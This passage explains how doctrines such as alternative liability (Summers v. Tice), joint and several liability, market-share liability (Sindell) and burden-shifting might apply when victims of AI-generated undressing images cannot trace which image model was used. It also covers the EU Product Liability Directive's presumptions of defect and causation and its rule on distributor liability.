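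In *Summers v. Tice* (1948), two hunters carelessly fired towards their companion and a pellet hit him in the eye. He could not prove whose shot it was, so California's Supreme Court required each hunter to show that it was not his, and held both liable when neither could. The Tennessee teenagers, who say that xAI and Stability each supplied the technology behind the same app, might use that rule if they cannot prove which model made their pictures. They would still have to show that both companies had been careless towards them. The rule becomes unfair when there are many suspects, such as twenty.

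Under joint and several liability, when several parties together cause one indivisible harm, the victim can collect all her damages from any of them, and whoever pays can then pursue the others. This protects her when the hobbyist is broke, but it doesn't help her identify the base developer. Many states have also limited the rule. *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* (2026) tested one limited version on mock jurors, in which the rule applies only to a defendant with more than 51% of the fault. A base developer would rarely reach that share. Colorado's 2026 AI law divides liability between developers and deployers in proportion to their fault, but only in discrimination cases.

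Market-share liability is the closest fit for cases where nobody can trace which model was used. Between the 1940s and 1971, many American companies sold DES, a drug for pregnant women that caused cancer in some of their daughters. Decades later, the daughters could not tell which company had made the pills their mothers took. In *Sindell v. Abbott Laboratories* (1980), California's Supreme Court let them sue companies that together held a substantial share of the market, with each paying in proportion to its sales. Under the same rule, if one image model powered 60% of undressing apps, its developer would pay $60,000 of a $100,000 award. Over many cases, each company would pay for roughly the harm it had caused.

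Courts have seldom extended this rule beyond DES, and it suits image models badly. DES was the same drug whoever made it, whereas one image model may have a filter and another none. Dividing damages by downloads would charge careful and careless developers at the same rate. A court could adjust the shares for risk, but it would need the evidence about filters and fine-tuning that claimants struggle to get.

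Hilbert would shift the burden of proof more generally. He points to the American law on cleaning up polluted land, which makes each contributor liable and requires any contributor that claims to owe less to prove it. He would also presume a system defective when it causes a foreseeable kind of harm, unless the company shows that it took adequate care. That would help a claimant who knows which companies were in the chain but cannot see inside their models.

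The EU's presumptions of defect and causation have a similar but weaker effect for harms that its Product Liability Directive covers. They don't identify the maker, but another rule in the directive encourages sellers to do so. A distributor can be liable in the manufacturer's place if no manufacturer, importer or similar party in the EU can be found and the distributor does not name its own supplier or the manufacturer within a month of being asked. For a commercial distributor, keeping a record of where a model came from is therefore cheaper than paying for harm the model caused.
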